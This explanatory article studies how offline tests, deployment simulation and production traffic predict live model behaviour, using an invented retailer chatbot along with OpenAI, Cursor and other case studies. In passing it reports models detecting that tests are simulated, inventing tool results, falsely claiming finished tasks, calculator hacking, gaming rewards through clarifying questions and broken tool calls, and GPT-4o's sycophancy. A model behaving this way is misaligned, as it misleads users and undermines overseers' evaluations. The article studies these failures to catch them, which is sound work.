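The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports in its summary of the study that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. But the gap varied by 27.2 points between models, enough to reverse some comparisons. A model that scores 20 points lower than another in the test will do about 7 points better in production if it has the largest gap and the other has the smallest.

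OpenAI also warns that an unchanged test can become less realistic as models improve, because more capable models are better at detecting synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look planted. A model might detect that a payment service is simulated when its predecessor did not, and part of the difference between their scores would then come from the simulation. Deployment simulation, in which a model continues real conversations, removes some of these clues, but inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still reveal that it is a test.

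Hsu and Arnesen studied whether agents respect warnings, not how well they complete their tasks, so their results don't show that the retailer's model would issue refunds more successfully in production than in a benchmark. Six models from one company are also too few to establish which way such gaps usually go. The retailer could look for the problem by reading the model's reasoning on a sample of its benchmark tasks. If the model often speculates about what the test is checking, the engineers could rerun those tasks with the purpose stated plainly and see whether the score changes.

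## Tests built from production traffic

The retailer's engineers could build a test from real customer conversations instead of inventing customers. They would cut each conversation off just before the model's reply and have the new model write that reply. A production-seeded test like this contains requests in roughly the proportions of live traffic, so the engineers don't have to anticipate cases like the bereaved customer.

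OpenAI tried this on ChatGPT and published the results in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls the method deployment simulation and compares its forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

### How deployment simulation works

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which gives them a prefix, and delete the rest.
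2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, settle on a fixed grading prompt for each kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is their forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

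Unlike a benchmark score of 84%, a forecast of 25 hateful replies per 100,000 is a prediction about traffic, so developers can check it against later traffic and find out whether it was wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The models were four GPT-5 releases (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), all in versions that reason before answering. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool call.

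They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts that OpenAI had chosen because earlier models misbehaved on them, and these covered only nine of the categories. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not all made before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After the launch, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

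### How good the forecasts were

The method was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, as long as the change was large. The table covers the nine categories that both methods could forecast, across three model changes. The last two rows come from regrouping the study's published results.

| Change in the live rate | Right direction, simulation | Right direction, difficult prompts |
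|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| At least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Half of the difficult prompts' failed predictions were about extremism. The models' unsafe rate on the extremism prompts was 0.0% every time, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without that category, the simulation's lead over the difficult prompts is much narrower. For small changes, neither method did much better than guessing, and a company doesn't know beforehand which changes will be large.

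Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The next table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
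| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is closest to the retailer's false messages about refunds. Its rate tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 would typically be about 15 or 6.7.

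The simulation still failed to beat the assumption that nothing would change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable the forecast made the observed counts:

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies checked and K is the number with the misbehaviour. Errors on common misbehaviour count heavily in this score. Without made-up facts and calculator hacking, the simulation would have beaten the assumption of no change, but without the tool-results category as well, it would have narrowly lost. The result therefore depends on three categories out of 20. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9, where smaller changes made the assumption of no change harder to beat.

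The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming the rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would have given an estimate only about 3 times too low. The audit step did find calculator hacking when the researchers ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced the behaviour. They treat this as limited evidence because they ran the check in hindsight and the behaviour was fairly common.

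The simulated conversations were hard for a model to tell from real ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified conventional tests, including coding and maths benchmarks, as tests at least 98.9% of the time.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. Any difference between this simulation and the live rate can't come from changed conversations. The overall error is then a product of two parts:

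forecast / live rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / live rate)

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 12 and the live rate is 36. Changed conversations account for a 1.2-fold error and the unfaithful simulation for a 3-fold error. Multiplied together, they make a 3.6-fold error. If the two errors had gone in opposite directions, they would have partly cancelled.

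For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this mismatch.

This finding is evidence that traffic drift alone does not explain gaps between offline and live results. The retailer's engineers could run the same check by replaying offline the conversations that customers had with the tuned model. If the model does as well as it did on the benchmark but customers got worse results, the test set-up differs from production, perhaps in its system prompt, tool definitions or lack of timeouts. If the replayed score is as low as the live one, a change in customers' requests is the more likely explanation.

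The retailer's traffic may drift more than ChatGPT's did between one release and the next. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. A 2.5-fold error caused only by changes in the conversations would also matter to a company trying to predict how many refunds will fail.

### Choosing which weeks to sample

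Rates of misbehaviour typically changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, but the largest changes occurred when a new model replaced the old one. The researchers had sampled traffic from a long period, and they concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. They can't be sure, because OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks, which could have changed the rates.

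A long period does protect against seasonal effects. If the retailer samples only from November, the test will contain few conversations like those in January, when customers return unwanted gifts. A reasonable compromise is to use the most recent weeks and add some conversations from the same season a year earlier, with the stored answers updated.

### When a better model attracts harder requests

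Replaying old conversations can't show how customers would respond to the new model's replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. But *When Both Sides Adapt* gives an invented example in which users' reactions reverse the result.

Two models draft emails for 100 users each, and both write a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. The better model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages its users to make harder requests. The better model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the weaker model on 30%. In the second round, the better model gets 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the weaker model gets 10 difficult and 80 routine. The better model's overall success rate is now 72% and the weaker model's is 83%. The weaker model would therefore win an A/B test that counts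 usable drafts, even though it is only as good at routine requests and is worse at difficult ones.

The paper also gives a condition under which a replay and an A/B test must agree on which model is better. In simple terms, the lead in the replay has to be larger than the most that changed requests could take away:

largest loss = share of traffic that changes × (new model's best success rate − its worst)

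In the retailer's invented figures, the tuned model's success rate ranged from 85% on covered requests to 30% when tools changed or failed. If the new model changes the kind of request in at most 10% of traffic, the largest possible loss is 10% of that 55-point gap, or 5.5 points. A model with an 8-point lead on replayed conversations would still be ahead after that loss, but one with a 3-point lead might not be.

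### Replaying conversations that use tools

A test that replays a refund request must not issue a real refund. This problem is worse for coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the test, GPT-5.5 was the candidate model and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

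On its own, the simulating model was unconvincing. The researchers gave it four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including a service failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run some commands for real
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

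To measure realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated versions of the same task. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

When GPT-5.4 was simulated on its own past tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is more direct evidence that agents behave the same way in a simulation than a judge's failure to spot the simulation, which doesn't prove that they do. The original conversation becomes less useful when the candidate model acts differently from the original model, because the log has no responses to the candidate's new calls.

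The retailer's tools are simpler, so a small imitation of the order database and the payment service would cover most conversations and be more predictable than a language model. The logs would still be valuable for the failures, since they record what the payment service returned when it was slow and what was in the model's context by then.

### Using public conversations instead

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to share their chats. The researchers had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 write new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

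The average error using WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes WildChat useful to an outside auditor with no alternative, but not accurate enough to settle a close decision.

WildChat works much less well for tool use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger in six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished, than in the other categories. Around two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. The retailer could use WildChat to look for general bad behavior in a model, but it would learn little about how the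 model handles refunds.

### From misbehaviour to task success

Deployment simulation forecasts how often a model misbehaves. It doesn't measure whether the model completes the user's task, and none of the comparisons isolates the effect of RL fine-tuning. The ChatGPT study also left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. A chatbot like the retailer's would usually use the API.

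The Copilot project tests more directly whether benchmarks built from production traffic predict live results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a "pseudo-online" benchmark made from recorded editing sessions. The programmer had accepted the old model's suggestion in a third of the sessions and rejected it in another third, and in the rest the model had suggested nothing. A language-model judge is given a record of what happened and assesses whether the new model's suggestion should be accepted. Another benchmark, Simulation Tests, replays recorded sessions and compares suggestions with human-labelled answers.

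The engineers compared offline scores with the results of 20 A/B experiments over the project's two phases. The table shows rank correlations, which can range from −1 to +1.

| Offline score | Live result | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-online acceptances per rejection | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-online acceptances per rejection | Characters kept after 5 minutes | +0.10 | −0.24 |
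| Simulation Tests, total | Accepted suggestions | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Dismissed suggestions | +0.84 | +0.60 |

The pseudo-online benchmark seems to measure which suggestions annoy programmers, but not which ones they keep. Higher totals on Simulation Tests correlated with more dismissals, perhaps because models that make more suggestions score better. None of the correlations was statistically significant after the engineers corrected for the number of correlations they had tested. Even the correlation of −0.71 has a 95% interval from −0.95 to −0.09.

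Twenty experiments are too few to settle the matter, and noise makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, treats each past change to a product as one data point, with an offline gain and a live gain. Random error in both measurements shrinks the squared correlation between them:

observed r² = true r² × reliability of the offline gains × reliability of the live gains

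Reliability is the share of the measured variation between changes that comes from real differences rather than noise. In Schultzberg's example, a true r² of 0.6 appears as 0.24 when the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The Copilot benchmarks could therefore predict production results better than the measured correlation suggests. The correlation may also be understated because the engineers had already used offline scores to choose most of the candidates, and removing low scorers usually weakens a correlation.

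The relationship between offline and live results can be weak even when it is measured precisely. Schultzberg also analysed 183 changes from a public archive of experiments by the media site Upworthy. The offline measure predicted live results only weakly, and his decision rule would have sent every change to an A/B test.

*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a stronger link, a correlation of 0.67 between a language model's offline scores and A/B results, but the scores were for proposed business strategies rather than a model's replies. OpenAI says that improving a long-running agent on tests made from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging, but it again concerns safety rather than task success. No published study appears to show that a benchmark built from production traffic reliably predicts how much RL fine-tuning will improve task success for live users.

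### Building a test with a small team

A small team can still build a useful test, as long as it checks the results against live outcomes. The retailer might begin by drawing one customer message at random from each of several hundred recent conversations. Drawing from all messages equally, as OpenAI did, gives long conversations more weight, so one long complaint could supply a dozen test cases.

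The sample should include conversations that timed out or ended in an error, and ones that customers abandoned. For each one, the engineers need the tool definitions in use at the time, every tool response and the model's calls before any repair. They should store this raw record instead of a finished prompt. The Copilot engineers replay recorded sessions through a simulator, which lets them rebuild the test cases whenever the prompt format changes.

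Some cases need a longer prefix. To test recovery from a timeout, the engineers can end the prefix after the error message and let the new model continue. This guarantees that the new model faces the error, but the old model made the failed call, so these cases can't show whether the new model would have made the same one.

#### Privacy

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, removed identifying information automatically and published only overall rates. The retailer can't just delete order numbers, because the model needs them to make a correct refund call. Its engineers can instead replace each name and number with an invented one, using the same replacement throughout the conversation, the tool responses and the imitation database. They need to confirm that customers' consent covers this use. Customers who consent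 may also ask different things from those who don't.

#### Labels

The old model's reply may be wrong, so somebody has to decide what should have happened. The customer's next message can help. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find and diagnose failures from how users respond. However, a customer falsely promised a refund may well say thank you. Payment records from the following week are better evidence, and staff can label the cases where those records are inconclusive.

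Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are failures, and a grader catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the good replies. It will flag 90 real failures and 99 good replies, so the measured failure rate will be 1.89%. A person should therefore check the flagged replies, and some of the unflagged ones, before anyone reports a rate.

### How many conversations a 1% failure needs

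Suppose the new model falsely announces a refund in 1% of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance that a sample of n contains no such failure is 0.99ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

One example is enough to show that the failure exists, but measuring it takes more. The figures below use standard approximations.

| Aim | Conversations |
|---|---|
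| 95% chance of at least one example | 299 |
| 95% chance of at least ten examples | About 1,570 |
| Rate known to within half a percentage point | About 1,520 |
| 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% between two models | About 2,300 for each model |

A case that makes up about 1% of traffic has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 conversations, the size of the retailer's original test set. Finding no failures in such a small sample is also weak evidence that failures are rare. In a survey during the Copilot project, none of 25 programmers said that suggestions had got worse, but the true share could still have been as high as 11.3%.

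Targeted sampling can greatly reduce the number of conversations engineers need to sample. Suppose all the false announcements happen when a tool fails, which is 5% of conversations, and the model makes one in 20% of those. The overall rate is still 1% (0.05 × 0.2), but if the engineers sample only conversations with a tool failure, they need just 14 for a 95% chance of seeing an example. They can then multiply the rate they find by 5% to estimate the overall rate. They still need the random sample, because the targeted one misses problems in conversations where no tool fails.

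This kind of test can't reliably measure much rarer failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI's LASER can help by combining simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth checking. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes estimating how often a model produces rare harmful replies by making unsafe versions of it that produce them more often.

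### Keeping the test current and separate

The retailer should draw a new sample regularly, perhaps monthly, and run both the old and the new model on it, so that a change in the requests isn't mistaken for a change in the model. When the returns period changes, the retailer also has to correct the stored answers in any older samples it still uses.

A small permanent set of past incidents is also worth keeping. The Copilot engineers built one with 19 cases after finding the misplaced insertions that their live experiments had missed. Scores on this set had almost no correlation with live results in the second phase, but the cases don't need to be typical of traffic because the engineers use them to reject models that repeat known mistakes.

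To keep test conversations out of training, the engineers should set them aside before preparing any training data and divide the logs by customer and date instead of by message. If they divide by message, the model could train on the start of a complaint and be tested on the rest. They also need separate examples for adjusting the grader. The Copilot engineers used the same pseudo-online cases to calibrate their grader and to report results, and they acknowledge that those results may not be fully independent. If the retailer compares many versions of its model, it should save one set of conversations for the final choice, because the best score will partly reflect luck.

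Once a team trusts an offline test enough to release changes on its scores alone, it no longer runs the A/B tests that would show whether those scores still predict results in production. Schultzberg recommends still A/B testing a random share of the changes that pass offline, and a share of the rejected ones if needed.

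## Training on production traffic and releasing in stages

The retailer can use recent conversations for both training and testing, provided it keeps the two sets separate. Engineers can train the model on simulated tasks in a copy of the production system, train it on logs of what users did, or turn users' reactions to the current model into a reward.

| Training source | Mismatch it removes | Problem it adds |
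|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks in the production harness | Unfamiliar tools, schemas and prompts | Invented users, and signs that the task is a simulation |
| Recorded traffic | Invented requests | Outdated tools, and users' mistakes treated as correct answers |
| Live user responses | Invented users and old requests | Noisy rewards that the model can exploit, with real users affected |

### Simulated tasks in the production harness

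Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 mainly with simulated tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used RL in the harness that customers use. Each attempt runs in its own virtual computer, and a copy of Cursor's production backend supplies tools such as code search.

The researchers deliberately made some tools behave differently in training than in production. For example, a tool may check its arguments more strictly in training to encourage precise calls. Ronacher suspects that the opposite, a tolerant harness, caused the invented fields in Pi's editing tool.

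Cursor measures progress with CursorBench, a benchmark built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives both a task and a reference solution (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one task is an error trace followed by the word "fix". Collecting tasks this way probably leaves out requests that the engineers gave up on, which may be the ones that agents handle worst.

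The table shows scores that Cursor measured in its own harness. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing, and Terminal-Bench tests work on the command line.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Kimi's developer reports a score of 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost the same as Composer 2's. Kimi may therefore have lost about 8 points because it was working in an unfamiliar harness, and Cursor's training may mostly have recovered those points. Other settings could also differ between the two measurements. The gain on CursorBench is much larger, but it combines the effects of RL and the extra training on code.

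These are all benchmark scores, so they don't show how much Composer 2 helped customers. Jain reports that CursorBench's model rankings match live measurements more closely than those of public benchmarks do. Live tests still catch problems that CursorBench misses, such as code that satisfies the grader but feels worse to the developer.

Jackson and colleagues say that the user is the hardest part of production to simulate. The retailer could copy its refund tools quite accurately and add random timeouts, but its simulated customers would probably explain themselves more clearly than real ones do. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model also sometimes recognises that its computer environment is fake and tries tricks to earn more reward there.

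### Recorded traffic

When a programmer corrects a model's suggestion, the corrected code shows what the model could have written. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used this to train a code-completion model at the Chinese technology company Tencent:

1. When the model makes a suggestion, the software saves the code before and after the cursor.
2. It watches the gap between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code.
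3. It treats whatever code then fills the gap as the correct answer.
4. A language model shortens that answer to the length of one suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples.
5. The model learns to reproduce the shortened answers.

This is SFT rather than RL, so it shows what recorded traffic can contribute but not how well RL would work on the same data. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of all code that came from the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Acceptance also rose among users outside the company, from 25.0% to 37.6%.

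Dong and colleagues used A/B tests to help choose the mix of training data, but they don't report assigning users at random for these overall comparisons. They also kept changing how they prepared the data during the five months, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of any one change.

A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Suppose programmers accept an average of 25.7 out of every 100 suggestions. If the model withholds 28 that they would have rejected, the rate rises to 35.7% (25.7 / 72), even though programmers accept no more suggestions than before. The training data did include examples where the right answer was to suggest nothing. However, making fewer suggestions wouldn't by itself increase the share of code that came from the model, so the suggestions probably improved too.

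Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code isn't always a good answer, because a programmer may settle for a quick workaround. If the programmer accepts a mediocre suggestion, the next model may learn to repeat it. Training on old logs can also reinforce outdated behavior. A model that trains on the retailer's conversations from before the argument was renamed will get more practice at writing the old name, `order_id`.

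Staff who take over a failed conversation can correct the model's refund call, which the retailer's customers can't do. Their work would supply correct examples for the requests that the model handled badly. If a staff member found a way to pay the bereaved customer, the retailer could see in the log which tool the model had lacked.

### Live user responses

Cursor also trains Composer on customers' reactions to the version they are using, a process it calls real-time RL. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The software collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the reactions into rewards and updates the model. The new version must pass offline tests, including CursorBench, before it replaces the old one. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained, which makes an update less likely to reinforce a behaviour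 too strongly.

In an A/B test, Cursor measured these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't say whether the percentages are relative or absolute. If users had kept 80% of edits before, a relative rise of 2.28% would be 1.8 percentage points. The results suggest that live training helped a little, but they don't show whether more simulated training would have helped as much.

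Live rewards are noisier than simulated ones. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times and GRPO can compare the attempts, but a real request normally gets only one. If one of the retailer's customers leaves angry, the engineers can't tell from that conversation alone whether the reply was bad or the problem had no good solution. They need many conversations before differences between customers' problems average out.

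The model also has to be good before live training starts. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. A failed attempt in production can also leave a customer without a refund, while in simulation it only wastes computing time.

### How the model can exploit users' reactions

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues explain that the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward. Without a fix, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. It had earlier fixed a related fault that let the model avoid penalties by writing broken tool calls.

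An invented example shows how this could look like progress. Suppose Composer receives 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and users keep 90% of its edits on the easy requests and 50% on the hard ones, or 74 edits out of 100. If Composer asks a question instead of attempting each hard request, users keep 54 edits out of 60. The share of edits kept rises from 74% to 90%, but the number kept falls by 20. Anyone monitoring the share also has to monitor how often the model attempts an edit.

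Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to game its reward, and that a reward that truly captures what users want can only improve the model. But users' immediate reactions may not reflect what they want, or what is good for them.

OpenAI released an update with this problem in April 2025. It made GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the RL stage had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

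The checks before release gave conflicting results:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** suggested that the small group of users who tried the new model liked it.
- **Expert testers** were more worried about its tone and style, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Its A/B tests measured ratings, preferences and usage. Since ratings were also part of the training reward, a model that had learned to win approval could do well in both training and the tests. By contrast, Meta's A/B test of V12 exposed a problem because engagement fell even though the reward model scored V12's replies higher.

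In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the mistake partly to relying too much on short-term feedback. The retailer would run the same risk if it rewarded the model whenever a customer said thank you. It should keep at least one later outcome, such as whether the money arrived, out of the reward and use it only to check the model.

### A reported gain over three months

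*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) reports a success that seems to contradict the retailer's experience. Its model helps financial advisers look up information through more than 15 company systems. Liu trained it with SFT, then GRPO, then DPO. According to the paper, deployment raised task completion from 62% to 91% and cut tool errors from 38% to 14% over three months. ToolRLA appears to be unrelated to the ToolRL models.

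The reward for correct tool use multiplies three scores:

correctness = valid tool names × share of required tools called × accuracy of the arguments

The three scores are multiplied, and the first is 1 if every tool exists and 0 otherwise, so good arguments can't make up for an invented tool. In an offline comparison, adding the scores instead lowered task completion from 88% to 80%. The full reward also includes points for format and efficiency, and a penalty of 10 for breaking financial rules.

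The headline figures match the results on FA-Bench, an offline test of 500 production queries, exactly. The paper's separate table of live results measures other things:

| Live measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers retrying a request manually | 28% | 9% |
| Advisers abandoning a request | 35% | 14% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Time per consultation | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |

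These improvements are large, but the live results can't show how much RL contributed. The old system was a chain of separate models with fixed routing between them, and the new one changed the architecture, the prompts and several stages of training at once. Liu also reports no control group that kept the old system during the same months. The offline test comes closer to isolating RL's effect, because it compares two stages of the same model, which completed 68% of tasks after SFT and 88% after GRPO.

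About every two or three weeks, the project added verified production failures to its training data, so the results also don't show that a fixed model stayed good for three months. Liu credits this process with raising completion from 88% at launch to 91%, but in the offline comparison the same three points are attributed to DPO. It is also unclear how the error analysis could cover 200 failed cases from FA-Bench, since a 9% failure rate on 500 queries would produce only 45. Repeated runs could explain the difference, but Liu doesn't mention any.

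Satisfaction settled at 4.3 by week 12, which Liu takes as ruling out a novelty effect. But the data end soon after that, at about three months, so they wouldn't show a later decline.

The project had a problem similar to the retailer's renamed argument. When another system renamed a field, the training simulator, which updated its data weekly, gave every attempt an accuracy score of zero for two days. A training set-up that copies production needs the same schema checks as production.

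### Shadow runs, canaries, rollbacks and alarms

Even a well-trained model can fail in ways that offline tests miss, so the retailer should release it in stages.

In a shadow run, the new model receives a copy of each live request, but customers see only the current model's replies. The harness checks the new model's tool calls but doesn't run any that would change something. A shadow run uses current requests and tool definitions, whereas deployment simulation replays stored conversations. If another team renamed the refund argument last night, a shadow run can expose the malformed calls today. It can't show how the new model would respond to a slow refund, because the refund call never runs.

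A canary release gives the new model to a small random group of customers, perhaps 5%. Engineers compare this group with customers who used the old model on the same days, which avoids the main weakness of ToolRLA's before-and-after comparison. A canary release reveals real tool errors and customers' reactions to them, but it can miss rare failures and harm that takes weeks to appear.

A rollback limits the damage from a failure by restoring the previous model, but something else has to detect the failure first. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

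Restoring the old model doesn't recover refunds paid by mistake. It also won't help if the failure comes from a renamed tool argument and the old model doesn't use the new name either. In conversations already under way, the old model has to continue from tool calls it didn't write, which can cause problems for customers. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a similar difficulty when Cursor's users switch models partway through a task. Cursor tells the new model that it is taking over and should avoid tools it doesn't have.

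Drift alarms monitor the model after release. Cursor sorts tool errors by cause, such as invalid arguments, timeouts and failures at an outside supplier. It treats every unknown error as a bug in the harness and sends an alert when the rate of unknown errors for any tool passes a fixed limit. For known errors, it sends an alert when the rate rises well above normal, and it calculates the normal rate separately for each tool and each model. If the rates were combined, a rise in refund errors could go unnoticed among thousands of successful order lookups.

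Heule and Katz report that a period of focused work raised the reliability of every tool to at least 99%, and often 99.9%. The chance of completing 50 independent tool calls without an error is 61% at 99% reliability and 95% at 99.9%.

| Failure | Shadow run | Canary release | Drift alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | Detects them before customers are affected | Detects them | Detects a later rise, for example after a schema change |
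| Poor recovery from errors | Mostly misses it | Detects it if enough errors occur | Detects it if the alarm tracks outcomes after errors |
| Wrong replies to unanticipated requests | Detects them only if people read the replies | Complaints reveal some | Can show that such requests are increasing |
| Replies that please customers but mislead them | Detects them only if people read the replies | Misses them if approval is the measure | Detects them through later outcomes, such as payment records |

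### A release rule that looks beyond the average

The retailer could require the new model to improve the overall success rate and also stay within a separate limit for each kind of failure that the average can hide. The limits below are invented, and each company would have to choose its own.

| Measure | How to measure it | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | Every call in the shadow run, before any repair | Rate at most 0.2 points above the old model's |
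| Recovery after errors | Deliberate faults offline, then real errors in the canary | Success at most 5 points lower offline and 10 points lower in the canary |
| Unanticipated requests | Recent conversations that staff have labelled, tested offline | Success at most 5 points lower |
| Overall success | All conversations in the canary | Higher than the old model's |

Conversations with malformed calls stay in the overall success rate, because leaving them out could raise the average.

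The engineers also need to allow for chance. For the two success rates with a limit on how far they can fall, the new model passes if:

(new rate − old rate) − 1.645 × standard error > −limit

This gives about 95% confidence that the true loss is smaller than the limit. A higher rate of malformed calls is worse, so for that measure the engineers add the error margin instead and check that the result is below 0.2 points.

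In the retailer's invented launch figures, RL raised overall success by 13.5 points, so a rule based on the average would approve the model. But success fell by 10 points on unanticipated requests and by 20 points when tools changed or failed. Both drops exceed the offline limits, so the separate checks would stop the release.

If the retailer could reliably recognise unanticipated requests, it could keep sending them to the old model and use the tuned model for the rest. Overall success at launch would then be 73.5% instead of 71.5%. Requests that run into tool failures are harder to route this way because the failures often happen after a model has started work.

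Ruling out a small drop in success rate takes many cases. If both models show the same success rate, about 50%, the retailer needs about 540 cases per model to rule out a 5-point drop. That is practical offline, where engineers can cause as many timeouts as they need. In production, suppose the retailer has 20,000 conversations a week and a tool fails in 5% of them. A canary receiving 5% of traffic would include about 50 of these failures a week. Even with the larger control group, ruling out a 5-point drop would take nearly six weeks, compared with about ten days for a 10-point drop, so the canary has a looser limit.

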